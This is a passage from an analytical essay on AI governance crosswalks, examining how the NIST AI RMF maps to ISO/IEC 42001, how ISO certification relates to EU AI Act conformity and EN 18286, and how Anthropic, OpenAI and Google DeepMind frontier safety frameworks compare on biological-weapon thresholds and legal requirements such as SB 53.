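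The row also omits the closest thing in the standard to a limit on remaining risk. Clause 6.1.3 requires designated managers to approve "acceptance of the residual AI risks". This is weaker than Measure 2.6 because it doesn't require the accepted risks to be within the organisation's tolerance, but a reader interested in Measure 2.6 would want to see it.

The table below classifies this row and four others. The third column gives the relation of the ISO text to the AI RMF item.

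| AI RMF item | ISO counterparts | Relation | What the bare link leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.6: demonstrate that the system is safe | Event logs, monitoring, verification, risk assessment (B.6.2.8, B.6.2.6, B.6.2.4, 8.2) | Supports | An organisation can do all four and find that its system is unsafe |
| Measure 1.1: choose ways to measure the most significant risks, and document any that will go unmeasured | Planning and risk assessment (6.1.1, 6.1.2) | Intersects with (by meaning) | The clauses don't call for a record of unmeasured risks |
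| Map 5.1: document the likelihood and size of each impact | Processes for assessing risks and impacts (6.1.2, B.5.2) | Supports (precedes) | An organisation can have a method and no results yet |
| Govern 2.2: train staff and partners in AI risk management | Competence (7.2) | Is supported by (example of) | An organisation can hire competent people and train nobody |
| Govern 1.7: retire AI systems safely | Operation and monitoring (B.6.2.6) | No relationship | B.6.2.6 doesn't mention retiring a system |

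The gap at Measure 1.1 matters because some of the worst AI risks are also the hardest to measure. The ISO standard requires an organisation to document the risks it identifies and determine their levels. The organisation could rate a risk "medium" based on a guess, and readers wouldn't know that no test for it exists. Measure 1.1 requires the organisation to disclose the lack of a test.

The omission in the Map 5.1 row is less serious. The row leaves out clauses 8.2 and 8.4 of the standard, which require organisations to carry out assessments and keep the results. An organisation that conforms to the whole standard will have done this anyway, so the omission mostly affects people who tick off rows one at a time.

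A bare link between Govern 2.2 and the ISO clause doesn't show in which direction evidence carries over. Training is one way to make people competent, so training records count towards the ISO clause. But evidence of competence doesn't show that anybody received training, because under the standard, competence can also come from education or experience.

Govern 1.7 is about decommissioning AI systems, but its only counterpart in the crosswalk covers monitoring, repairs, updates and support. The match is a stretch, even if monitoring might help an organisation decide when to retire a system. The standard mentions decommissioning in its control on human resources (B.4.6), but the crosswalk doesn't list that control for Govern 1.7.

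Other links are sound. Map 1.5 is about setting and documenting an organisation's risk tolerances. Its counterpart, clause 6.1.1, requires criteria for distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable risks. The clause covers nearly everything in Map 1.5 and much more, but the crosswalk presents this link in exactly the same way as the one for Govern 1.7.

### A draft, three wrong titles and many optional controls

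The crosswalk maps the final draft of the standard, which ISO/IEC (2023) put to a vote between 6 October and 1 December 2023. This seems to have done little harm to the clause numbers, as nearly all the titles in the crosswalk match the published version. There are three exceptions:

- Map 1.4 gives B.2.2 the title "Customers". B.2.2 is "AI policy", and "Customers" is the title of B.10.4.
- Govern 3.2 gives B.3.2 the title "Management review inputs", which belongs to 9.3.2. B.3.2 is "AI roles and responsibilities".
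- Map 1.5 gives 6.1.1 the title "Objective", which belongs to B.6.1.1. Clause 6.1.1 is "General", as the contents list in ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) confirms.

The draft can't explain these mismatches, because the crosswalk gives all three codes their correct titles in other rows. For Govern 3.2 and Map 1.5, the number fits the subject of the row, so the title is probably the mistake. Map 1.4 is harder to repair because it concerns the business value of an AI system, and either a policy informed by business strategy or a control on customers' needs could be relevant. If the mapper had given a reason for the link, readers would know which one to look up.

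A larger problem is that the codes starting with B refer to Annex B of the standard, which gives guidance that organisations can depart from without justification. Annex A contains 38 controls, phrased as requirements. Organisations can leave one out if they justify this in a "statement of applicability", which records the controls they consider necessary. Annex B restates the controls as recommendations and adds guidance on how to implement them.

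The crosswalk maps 34 of the 72 AI RMF items only to Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001. These include 12 of the 22 items under Measure, such as those on security, privacy and fairness. An organisation could therefore exclude every control that the crosswalk links to one of these items, give its reasons, and still conform to ISO/IEC 42001. Anyone reusing ISO evidence for the AI RMF needs to see the statement of applicability as well as the crosswalk.

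NIST's list has no newer crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, but it has two from August 2025 to related standards, both supplied by INCITS, an American standards committee. The first maps the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems. It covers the AI RMF's 19 categories and leaves eight of them blank, including all four under Manage. Readers can see from the blanks where they will find nothing, which they can't learn from a table with an entry in every row. The second maps the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, and marks whether each link covers all parts of a clause or only some. Neither crosswalk states relation types.

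NIST's revision of the AI RMF will change the other side of the crosswalk. According to NIST, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included an instruction to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Govern 3.1 and Map 1.2 both mention demographic diversity, so they may well change. The ISO standard, by contrast, requires organisations to determine whether climate change is relevant to them. Once NIST finishes, the crosswalk will link an old version of the AI RMF to a draft of the ISO standard.

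### Why links do not chain

All the crosswalks on NIST's list involve the AI RMF, which makes it tempting to use the AI RMF as a hub. An organisation with evidence for ISO/IEC 42001 could look up the matching AI RMF items, then use a second crosswalk to go from those items to a third framework. This can fail even if every link is correct. Suppose three frameworks each contain one item with two parts:

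- A = {test before release, train staff}
- B = {train staff, report incidents}
- C = {report incidents, keep logs}

A and B share staff training, and B and C share incident reporting. A and C share nothing, so an organisation that has done everything in A may have done none of C.

This happens with the real tables too. Microsoft's crosswalk links ISO/IEC 42001's clause on staff competence to Map 1.2, which is about having a team with varied expertise. Map 1.2 belongs to the category Map 1, which the INCITS crosswalk links to a clause of ISO/IEC 42005 titled "Geographical area and languages". Both links are defensible, since they concern the context of an AI system, but together they connect the skills of an organisation's staff to the places where its system operates.

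Some typed links do chain. If every item contains something, the following holds:

| A to B | B to C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Subset of | Subset of | A is a subset of C |
| Superset of | Intersects with | They overlap |
| Intersects with | Subset of | They overlap |
| Subset of | Intersects with | Nothing |
| Subset of | Superset of | Nothing |
| Intersects with | Intersects with | Nothing |

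These rules also require the same rationale for both links. If A and B are equal in meaning while B and C are equal in effect, A and C need not be equal in either. If A supports B and B supports C, A doesn't necessarily support C, because A might help with a part of B that contributes nothing to C. Scarfone and colleagues warn users not to assume that A supports B in the same way as B supports C. Readers of a bare crosswalk can't tell which row of the table applies.

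Chaining can still suggest links to check. Saxton's *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (2026), a page on a personal website, links Govern 1.1, on understanding legal requirements for AI, to control RSK-04. Saxton's companion page, *ISO/IEC 42001* (2026), partly links the same control to clause 4.2, on the requirements of interested parties. Chaining the two pages connects Govern 1.1 to clause 4.2. Microsoft's crosswalk lacks this link, but the link is sensible because regulators are interested parties and many of their requirements are legal.

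### Coverage percentages

People who use crosswalks often want to know how much of one framework another covers. The usual answer is the share of items with at least one link, which depends on whose items they count and how finely they divide them. Microsoft's crosswalk alone supports several answers:

| Items counted | Linked | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF, most detailed items | 72 | 72 | 100% |
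| ISO, most detailed clauses and all controls | 65 | 70 | 93% |
| ISO, most detailed clauses only | 27 | 32 | 84% |
| ISO, the seven main clauses (4 to 10) | 7 | 7 | 100% |

The links are the same in every row. The five ISO clauses that never appear include 8.1, which requires an organisation to put its chosen controls into practice and monitor whether they work. Omitting 8.1 lowers the figure by a few percentage points, or not at all if only main clauses are counted. Each figure also counts the empty link at Govern 1.7 the same as the good one at Map 1.5.

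Coverage figures for the same two documents can differ widely depending on the direction of comparison. TheArtOfService's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) vs ISO/IEC 23894:2023* gives a coverage of 1%, because only one of 72 AI RMF items has a link. The vendor's reverse comparison, *ISO/IEC 23894:2023 vs NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, gives 33%, or 11 of 33 ISO items.

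The change of direction can't alone explain this difference. A single link connects one item on each side, and the first page lists 110 items in the ISO standard, so the reverse figure should have been 1 in 110. The second page uses different links and different lists of items, with 31 items in the AI RMF and 33 in the ISO standard, compared with 72 and 110 on the first page. Someone could also claim 100% from the INCITS crosswalk for the same pair, because all four functions of the AI RMF have counterparts.

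TheArtOfService explains that its 1% counts possible links that no one has reviewed yet, and that mappings are judgements. But a manager who saw only the headline figure might pay for far too much work after reading one page, or too little after reading the other. A coverage figure should come with at least the direction of the mapping, the list of items counted and the kinds of link accepted.

### A pointer for readers

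Defenders of crosswalks can reply that this criticism misses their purpose, which is to point readers to passages worth reading, and that nobody should treat a crosswalk as proof of anything. Scarfone and colleagues largely agree. They recommend the crosswalk style for directing people to more information, for mapping weakly related items, and for mappers with few resources. They also say that users of untyped mappings still have to read both documents.

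I think this reply succeeds for people who do read the cited passages. The row for Measure 2.6 points a compliance officer to four passages in a standard of about fifty pages, and anybody who reads the one on event logs will see that logs don't demonstrate safety. A crosswalk shouldn't also have to show how closely the passages match, but it should cite the right ones. On that count, this crosswalk is useful but uneven. The row for Measure 2.6 omits the clause on accepting residual risk, the row for Govern 1.7 cites the wrong control, and the row for Map 1.4 gives a number and title that don't match.

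But many people use a crosswalk because they don't want to read both documents. An easy way to protect them, which the guide recommends, is to state the mapping's intended users, its purpose and how complete it is. Scarfone and colleagues consider this especially important for a concept crosswalk, because its users have no other information about what the links mean. Microsoft's crosswalk has a title and a table but no statement of purpose. One sentence explaining that a link marks related reading, and doesn't mean that one item satisfies the other, would have prevented a lot of misuse.

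### Are typed mappings worth the cost?

A typed mapping would go further by distinguishing the link at Map 1.5 from the one at Govern 1.7. A reader in a hurry could skip every link marked "intersects with" or "no relationship" and reuse evidence only where one item contains the other. Typing also loses no information, since anyone can delete the column of types to get a bare crosswalk. Recovering the types from a bare crosswalk would require redoing the analysis.

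Assigning a type to each of this crosswalk's 280 links looks manageable. At ten minutes per link, it would take one expert about 47 hours, and a second expert would double the total. That isn't much for a document that thousands of organisations might consult. Finding missing links would mean checking all 72 × 70 = 5,040 possible pairs, which would take 840 hours at the same rate. Scarfone and colleagues also advise against mapping every weak connection, because a mapping with that many links would lose its value. A typed mapping is therefore much better at exposing weak links than at finding omissions, such as the missing clause at Measure 2.6.

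AI can make the first draft of a crosswalk faster to produce, but this shifts the work to checking, which is easier to skip. Saxton's two pages label each link "direct" or "partial" and give the date of the mapping and the mapper's level of confidence. Of the AI RMF's 72 items, 47 have a direct match among Saxton's controls and 25 have a partial one. Saxton drafted both mappings with AI on 9 November 2026 and reviewed all 137 items the next day. No second reviewer checked the confidence ratings.

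Mappers will also disagree. Scarfone and colleagues give no figures for how often this happens, but they rank supportive mappings as more subjective than set theory ones and recommend that other experts review a sample to limit individual bias. Even the good link at Map 1.5 is open to dispute. One mapper might call clause 6.1.1 a superset, because it requires criteria for acceptable risk and much else. Another might say the two only intersect, because Map 1.5 explicitly requires the criteria to be in writing and the clause does not. In a similar judgement call, the INCITS crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894 lists the clause "Communication and consultation" as having no match in the AI RMF, even though the AI RMF has a category, Govern 5, on engaging with the people involved.

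Disagreements over how two passages relate are a reason to label links carefully, since a crosswalk with unlabelled links hides them without resolving them. But a wrong label is dangerous, because a reader who sees "equal" has little reason to look up both passages, whereas one who sees an unlabelled link may still do so. Two mappers could independently label the same sample of thirty rows and publish how often they chose the same relation. If they agreed on only half, users would know to treat the labels as opinions.

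Even if every link were labeled correctly, the labels wouldn't show that the four ISO items linked to Measure 2.6 are not enough to meet it, even together. The guide uses "supports" for help "in whole or in part", so readers can't tell from the label how much work remains. Each label also covers only one pair of items, so four links marked "supports" don't show whether the four ISO items are enough when combined.

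A short note on each row would address this. For clause 4.1 of the ISO standard, on understanding an organisation's context, Saxton labels the matches "partial" and explains that no control calls for an explicit analysis of that context. The note is more useful than the label because it shows what work is missing. Microsoft's crosswalk would need 72 such notes, compared with 280 labels. The note for Measure 2.6 could read: "An organisation that has done all this must still show that its system is safe enough to deploy."

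## ISO certification and conformity with the EU AI Act

A vague link between two voluntary frameworks mostly leads to some wasted work for organisations, but the stakes are higher when the second framework is a law. Under the EU AI Act, a large company that neglects its duties on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system, while the Act's high-risk duties apply to a particular AI system and to the companies that supply and use it. The certificate therefore doesn't prove that a vendor's products comply with the Act, though vendors that hold one would naturally like customers to treat it as proof.

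### What an auditor certifies and what the Act regulates

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks that a company has the policies, procedures and records that the standard requires, and that staff follow them. The company sets the scope of its own management system, so the certificate may leave out a department or a product. Dhiman notes that certificates typically last three years, with annual surveillance audits. The company can therefore train and release a model between audits, before any auditor has seen the model's paperwork.

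The Act's requirements for a system depend on what the system is for. Software that scores private individuals for loans is high-risk because Annex III lists that use. The list doesn't include scoring businesses for loans, even if a company sells nearly the same software for both purposes. One certificate could cover both products, and a buyer couldn't tell from it that only one of them has to meet the high-risk requirements.

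Duties under the Act also depend on a company's role. A provider develops a system, or has somebody develop it, and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The provider has to design, test and document the system, while the deployer has to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. A bank that buys a system from a certified supplier still has its own duties as a deployer, and the supplier's certificate does not fulfil any of them.

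### Whose risk each one addresses

ISO/IEC 42001 uses ISO's general definition of risk, "effect of uncertainty", and companies usually apply it to their own objectives. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For high-risk systems, the relevant harm is to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

An AI system can reduce risk to a business while increasing risk to the people it affects. Suppose a lender earns €400 on each loan that a customer repays and loses €8,000 on each default. It can turn away 20 good customers to avoid one default and be no worse off. If a new model wrongly refuses 15 good applicants for every default it prevents, the lender gains €2,000 each time, and a register of business risks would show an improvement. But the 15 applicants go without loans, and if most of them belong to one ethnic group, the model may also be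 discriminating unlawfully.

The ISO standard also requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies, and a conscientious lender would discover the 15 applicants that way. But the standard leaves the lender to decide how much of this harm to accept. Providers make that judgement under the Act too, but they must first eliminate or reduce the risks as far as is technically feasible. A public authority that disagrees with their judgement can have the system taken off the market, whereas an ISO auditor can only refuse the certificate.

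### Article 17 and the presumption of conformity

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate corresponds most closely to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. That system must include 13 elements, among them a strategy for regulatory compliance, procedures for testing and for managing data, a system for monitoring products after sale, and a way to report serious incidents. Like the ISO standard, Article 17 is mostly about how an organisation works.

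Article 40 gives some standards a legal effect that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested to support an EU law. Once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that whoever follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this leaves it to public authorities to disprove conformity. (The Code of Practice for general-purpose models doesn't have this effect.)

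Two providers could have identical procedures for reporting serious incidents. If one follows a cited harmonised standard that covers such reporting, an inspector who finds its procedure inadequate has to show why. The other, even with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, still has to explain how its procedure meets Article 17. It may well succeed, because the Act allows providers to comply without following harmonised standards.

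Companies had few alternatives to ISO/IEC 42001 for almost three years. Marcelin (2026), in *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, recounts that the Commission requested standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The delay was one of the reasons that legislators gave for postponing the high-risk duties in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties now apply on these dates:

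| High-risk systems | Original date | Date as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The first standard written for the Act is EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the standard became applicable on 14 October. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), from the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced the citation five days later.

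EN 18286 is mainly about Article 17 of the EU AI Act. The requirements for the AI system itself are in Articles 8 to 15 and cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Separate standards will deal with most of these requirements, and Marcelin found that all of those standards were still in development in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* therefore exaggerates when it says, "This standard changes everything." A provider could follow EN 18286 fully and still have no presumption that its system is accurate or that its training data are suitable. Buyers could easily read too much into conformity with the new standard, even if they have learned not to do so with ISO certificates.

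Even the presumption for Article 17 is legally uncertain. Article 40, as adopted in 2024, applied the presumption for high-risk systems to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, but Article 17 is in the next section, among the duties of providers. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes* likewise describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. However, the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* calls for more standards to support a presumption for "requirements or obligations" in the high-risk chapter. The Commission presumably thinks the presumption covers Article 17, since there would otherwise have been little point in citing EN 18286. Courts have probably had little occasion to decide, since the duties don't apply until December 2027.

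### Two annexes that look alike

EN 18286 has two annexes that match its clauses with provisions of another document, Annex D with ISO/IEC 42001 and Annex ZA with the AI Act. Both are tables, and a hurried reader could mistake them for versions of the same thing. These details come from *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that CEN/CLC JTC 21, the committee responsible for European AI standards, sent out for comment in October 2025. The published version may differ.

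The draft labels both annexes "informative", which in a standard means that they contain no requirements. Article 40 and the citation in the Official Journal give Annex ZA legal significance. It identifies the clauses that confer the presumption of conformity, which lasts only as long as the Official Journal lists the standard. No law gives Annex D such significance. It is a crosswalk that doesn't state how the paired clauses relate.

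The tables also emphasise different parts of the standard:

| Clause of the draft | ISO/IEC 42001 (Annex D) | AI Act (Annex ZA) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 Strategy for regulatory compliance | Blank | Article 17(1), opening sentence and points (a) and (e) |
| 6 Planning | 6 Planning | None |
| 7.3 Communication | 7 Support | Article 17(1)(j), communication with authorities and others |
| 8.1 Actions to address risks | 8 Operation | Article 17(1)(g), if the risk management system complies with Article 9 |
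| 9.5 Reporting serious incidents | Blank | Article 17(1)(i) |
| 10 Performance evaluation | 9 Performance evaluation | None |

The clauses on planning, performance evaluation and improvement have nearly the same titles as clauses in the ISO standard, but none of them appears in Annex ZA. Annex D has blanks beside clause 4.4 and all of clause 9, on operation and control, although the blank beside clause 9 may just mean that ISO's clause on operation, one row up, should count for both rows. Annex ZA relies on clause 4.4, clause 9 or both for 7 of the 16 provisions it covers. So a company that used Annex D to estimate how much its ISO certificate would help it comply with the Act would find the best matches among the clauses that count least towards conformity.

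Annex D is unreliable even as a guide to the two texts. According to a note, the draft's passage on records of nonconformities, 9.6.2, is identical to part of clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, but Annex D omits this match and pairs ISO's clause 10 with a different clause. It also gives the draft's clause 4.2 the ISO title, "Understanding the needs and expectations of interested parties", when the draft's own heading is "Identifying regulatory requirements". This mistake hides one of the main differences between the documents, since a company can consult all its interested parties and still miss a law that applies to it.

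Annex ZA is much closer to a typed mapping. It marks Article 17(2), on adapting the quality management system to the provider's size, as "Not covered". Its row on risk management gives a provider the benefit of clause 8.1 only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9. EN 18286 can't establish that compliance, and the standard meant to do so is still in development.

### A credit-scoring system from a certified provider

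Larch, an imaginary software company, has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whose scope includes all its products. It sells a system that scores consumer loan applicants, and a bank wants to start using it in January 2028. Larch is the provider and the bank is the deployer. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) lists credit assessment among the uses whose duties were postponed, but those duties will apply by January 2028.

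Larch can extend its existing quality management system because the draft of EN 18286 doesn't require providers to maintain a separate one.

| What Larch already has | How far it carries over | What Larch must produce for the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned roles, training records, document control | Almost entirely, towards Article 17 | A named person or team responsible for compliance with the Act |
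| A procedure for handling incidents | Partly, towards Article 17 | A way to report serious incidents to authorities, normally within 15 days |
| A method for assessing risks and impacts | As a method | An assessment of how this system could harm loan applicants, and tests of the safeguards (Article 9) |
| Rules for data quality | As a procedure | Evidence that this system's data suit the people it will score (Article 10) |
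| A testing procedure | As a procedure | Accuracy, robustness and security results for this system (Article 15) |
| Document templates | As a starting point | Technical documentation, instructions for use and a declaration of conformity for this system |

Larch must also build in automatic logs and a way for bank staff to oversee the scores, and register the system in an EU database.

The bank's own work includes assessing how using the system will affect people's fundamental rights. Dhiman works through a similar case, in which a financial institution deploys a credit-scoring system and keeps that assessment in the same set of evidence as the model's documentation and bias tests. That is convenient when one institution builds and uses the system. When Larch sells to a bank, the bank is responsible for the assessment, although it may be able to draw on one Larch has already done.

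The tick for data is the most likely to mislead the bank. Dhiman's table of governance domains puts the ISO standard's data controls in the same row as Article 10 of the Act, which reasonably shows that they deal with the same subject. A vendor could easily turn that row into "Article 10: covered" in a crosswalk. But the ISO controls require Larch to define what counts as good data and ensure its data meet that definition, while Article 10 requires the data for this system to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people it will score, and requires Larch to examine the data for bias.

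Suppose Larch trained the system on 200,000 past loans and checked them for duplicates and missing values, as its rules require. Only 3,000 of the loans, or 1.5%, went to people under 25, who make up 15% of the bank's applicants. An auditor would find that Larch had followed its procedure, so the tick would be accurate about the company. The system might still judge young applicants poorly, and the bank would have no hint of it. Larch's checks would also miss that the records contain nobody whom past lenders turned down, since lenders only learn whether somebody repays if they grant the loan.

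The certificate has the advantage of being an independent check, though of the company rather than the product. For credit scoring, the Act lets providers assess their own systems without an outside body, so the alternative is the company's own word about its product. The bank could sensibly use the certificate to shorten a list of vendors, but it can't replace results on the system. The Act requires Larch's instructions for use to state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. If they give no figure for applicants under 25, the bank should ask for one before it signs.

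### One library of controls

Larch's table could also serve as an argument for crosswalks, because most of what Larch already has is useful under the Act and recreating it would be wasteful. Dhiman makes this case at length. Companies often hand ISO certification to a security team, the NIST framework to engineers and the Act to lawyers, and each team then builds its own list of AI systems, risk register and monitoring reports. Dhiman proposes a single library of controls instead. Each control links to the ISO clause, NIST item and article of the Act it serves, and to the evidence that somebody has carried it out.

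A company would first list its AI systems and classify each one under the Act. It would then define a set of controls for each level of risk, with a common core and some details that vary by country, and decide which documents can serve several purposes. It would update these controls and documents as laws and systems change. In the credit-scoring case, one bias evaluation could go to the ISO auditor, the bank's risk committee and a market surveillance authority.

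Dhiman finds that all three frameworks treat governance as work that continues throughout a system's life, put risk management at the centre, and require documentation and human oversight. All three also pay increasing attention to suppliers. A library with good links should reduce the confusion in the Larch example, because a control that serves the ISO standard but has no link to Article 10 is easy to spot.

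How well this works depends on whether the library records evidence for each system separately. Suppose Larch has 30 controls that apply to the whole company, such as its incident procedure, and 20 that apply to each system, such as the bias evaluation. If it sells four high-risk systems, it needs 30 + 4 × 20 = 110 records. Three teams working separately might keep 330, if every record mattered to all three frameworks, so the library could cut Larch's records by two thirds. But if the library stores only one record per control, it will contain 50. The 60 missing records would all be evidence about particular systems, which most of the high-risk requirements concern.

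Dhiman's design allows for this, since it distinguishes organisation-level controls from records for a particular system. Dhiman acknowledges that a library can't settle disagreements between the Act's fixed list of high-risk uses and a company's own measurements of risk, or turn an ISO certificate into conformity with the Act. Treating a voluntary certificate as evidence of legal compliance is, in Dhiman's words, "a category error with liability consequences". Dhiman was writing in mid-2026, before the Commission cited EN 18286. The citation provides part of the link between standards and law that Dhiman was waiting for, but only for providers that follow EN 18286 itself.

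The links also need maintenance. In 2026, legislators moved the Act's high-risk deadlines and NIST was revising its framework. A library with out-of-date links could be worse than no library if staff trust it. Dhiman adds that all three frameworks only partially cover general-purpose models and AI agents.

The savings are still a conjecture. Dhiman developed the library by analysing documents, with large cloud companies in mind, and hasn't tested it over time in real organisations. Dhiman suggests trying it on a portfolio of real systems and comparing it with separate programmes, to see how much duplicated work it removes and how many gaps people detect. Detecting gaps matters more for safety. If the library halved Larch's paperwork but its staff stopped noticing that a system had no bias evaluation, the bank's youngest applicants would suffer the consequences.

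## Comparing company safety frameworks

The EU AI Act binds Larch and the bank whether or not they agree with its wording, but companies that build the most capable AI models write their own frontier safety frameworks and can revise them. Anyone comparing these frameworks has to match documents that describe similar dangers in different words, and track changes to each one.

### Three policies on biological weapons

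Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has two, as does the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, where they are called High and Critical. In September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had one "critical capability level" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A critical capability level is the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main routes the company foresees. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a second type, "tracked" levels, in certain domains (Google DeepMind, 2025).

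| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | High: gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat | Gives actors with low to medium resources help that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Upper threshold | Replaces the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would need for a new weapon | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known or new one without human help | None in the 2025 version |
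| Test | No fixed test; evidence and reasoning in regular Risk Reports | Automated evaluations, then closer study | Early-warning evaluations, then a wider assessment |
| Safeguards | Filters, access controls and security; at the upper threshold, the same for more uses | High: before deployment; Critical: during development too | A safety case before broad deployment |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
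| What may weaken it | Stronger safeguards depend on other developers | A rival's release without similar safeguards | Security brings its full benefit only if the industry adopts it |

The test row is the vaguest. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urges Anthropic to adopt quantitative thresholds and the other two companies to make theirs measurable. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed another of its thresholds, on automating AI research, required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

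When a decision at Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that the company's models add little to the danger other companies' models already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported OpenAI's exception when it was introduced. To use it, OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

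The Google DeepMind entries on safety cases and security come from *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in company terms. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the 2026 version, calls the framework's new governance section thin.

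### Levels that only seem to match

The table makes the thresholds in each row look equivalent. For example, a model might be able to run automated laboratory equipment and make a known, regulated pathogen from start to finish without human help, but be unable to design a new one. It would reach OpenAI's Critical level but only the lower threshold in Anthropic's policy, because Anthropic's upper threshold is about new weapons. The table would therefore place the model in the bottom row for one company and the top row for the other.

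The safeguards don't match either. At Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. At its upper threshold, Anthropic extends its existing protections to more uses of the model and sends policymakers advice on detecting and responding to such weapons. It recommends that the industry do more at this point, including security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, but does not promise to reach that level itself.

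The lower thresholds look more alike, but they are loosely worded. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, objects that it's unclear whether OpenAI's High threshold means enabling 0.01% of novices or 100%. Google DeepMind's level depends on expected harm, which rises with both the number of people who try to build a weapon and the help each of them gets. The other two companies' thresholds don't refer to how many people will try.

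Companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. For its upper threshold, Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. Help that the 2023 models already provided would count towards OpenAI's threshold but not towards Anthropic's upper one.

A typed mapping could safely label the relation between these thresholds as "intersects with" at most, and the label would need a date because Anthropic revised its upper threshold in May 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the change. A cell that read "new weapons: threshold not reached" in both April and June would have referred to two different thresholds.

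### Company policies and the law

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice asks signatories for a similar but more detailed document. Companies therefore have to relate their own policies to both texts.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) presented a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as an explanation of how its practices align with both texts, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the Code's vocabulary, such as "systemic risk acceptance determination", and its risk tiers cover cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework has thresholds for biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the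 risks it tracks. A crosswalk between the two documents would therefore have no Preparedness Framework threshold to match with harmful manipulation.

Anthropic also deals with legal requirements in separate documents, partly because the law defines catastrophe differently. In the Responsible Scaling Policy, catastrophic risks are the most severe ones, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people could therefore be a catastrophe under Californian law but too small for either company's policy. A table that recorded only whether each document defines the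 harm it covers would not show this difference, because all three would get a tick.

The Code also allows a signatory to go on developing or releasing a model only if the signatory has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. But signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could both comply and stop at very different points.

Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the public can at least see when it weakens a commitment. This rule applies to the framework a company publishes under the law and may not cover a pledge that appears only in a voluntary policy.

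### Deciding that a policy matches

Lily Stelling and colleagues compared company documents with the third draft of the Code in *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025). For each measure, they collected relevant passages from the safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies. They found passages from at least five companies for most measures. A passage only had to be relevant to the measure, and they noted that a match did not indicate legal compliance. The third draft had 16 commitments on safety and security, but the final Code has ten.

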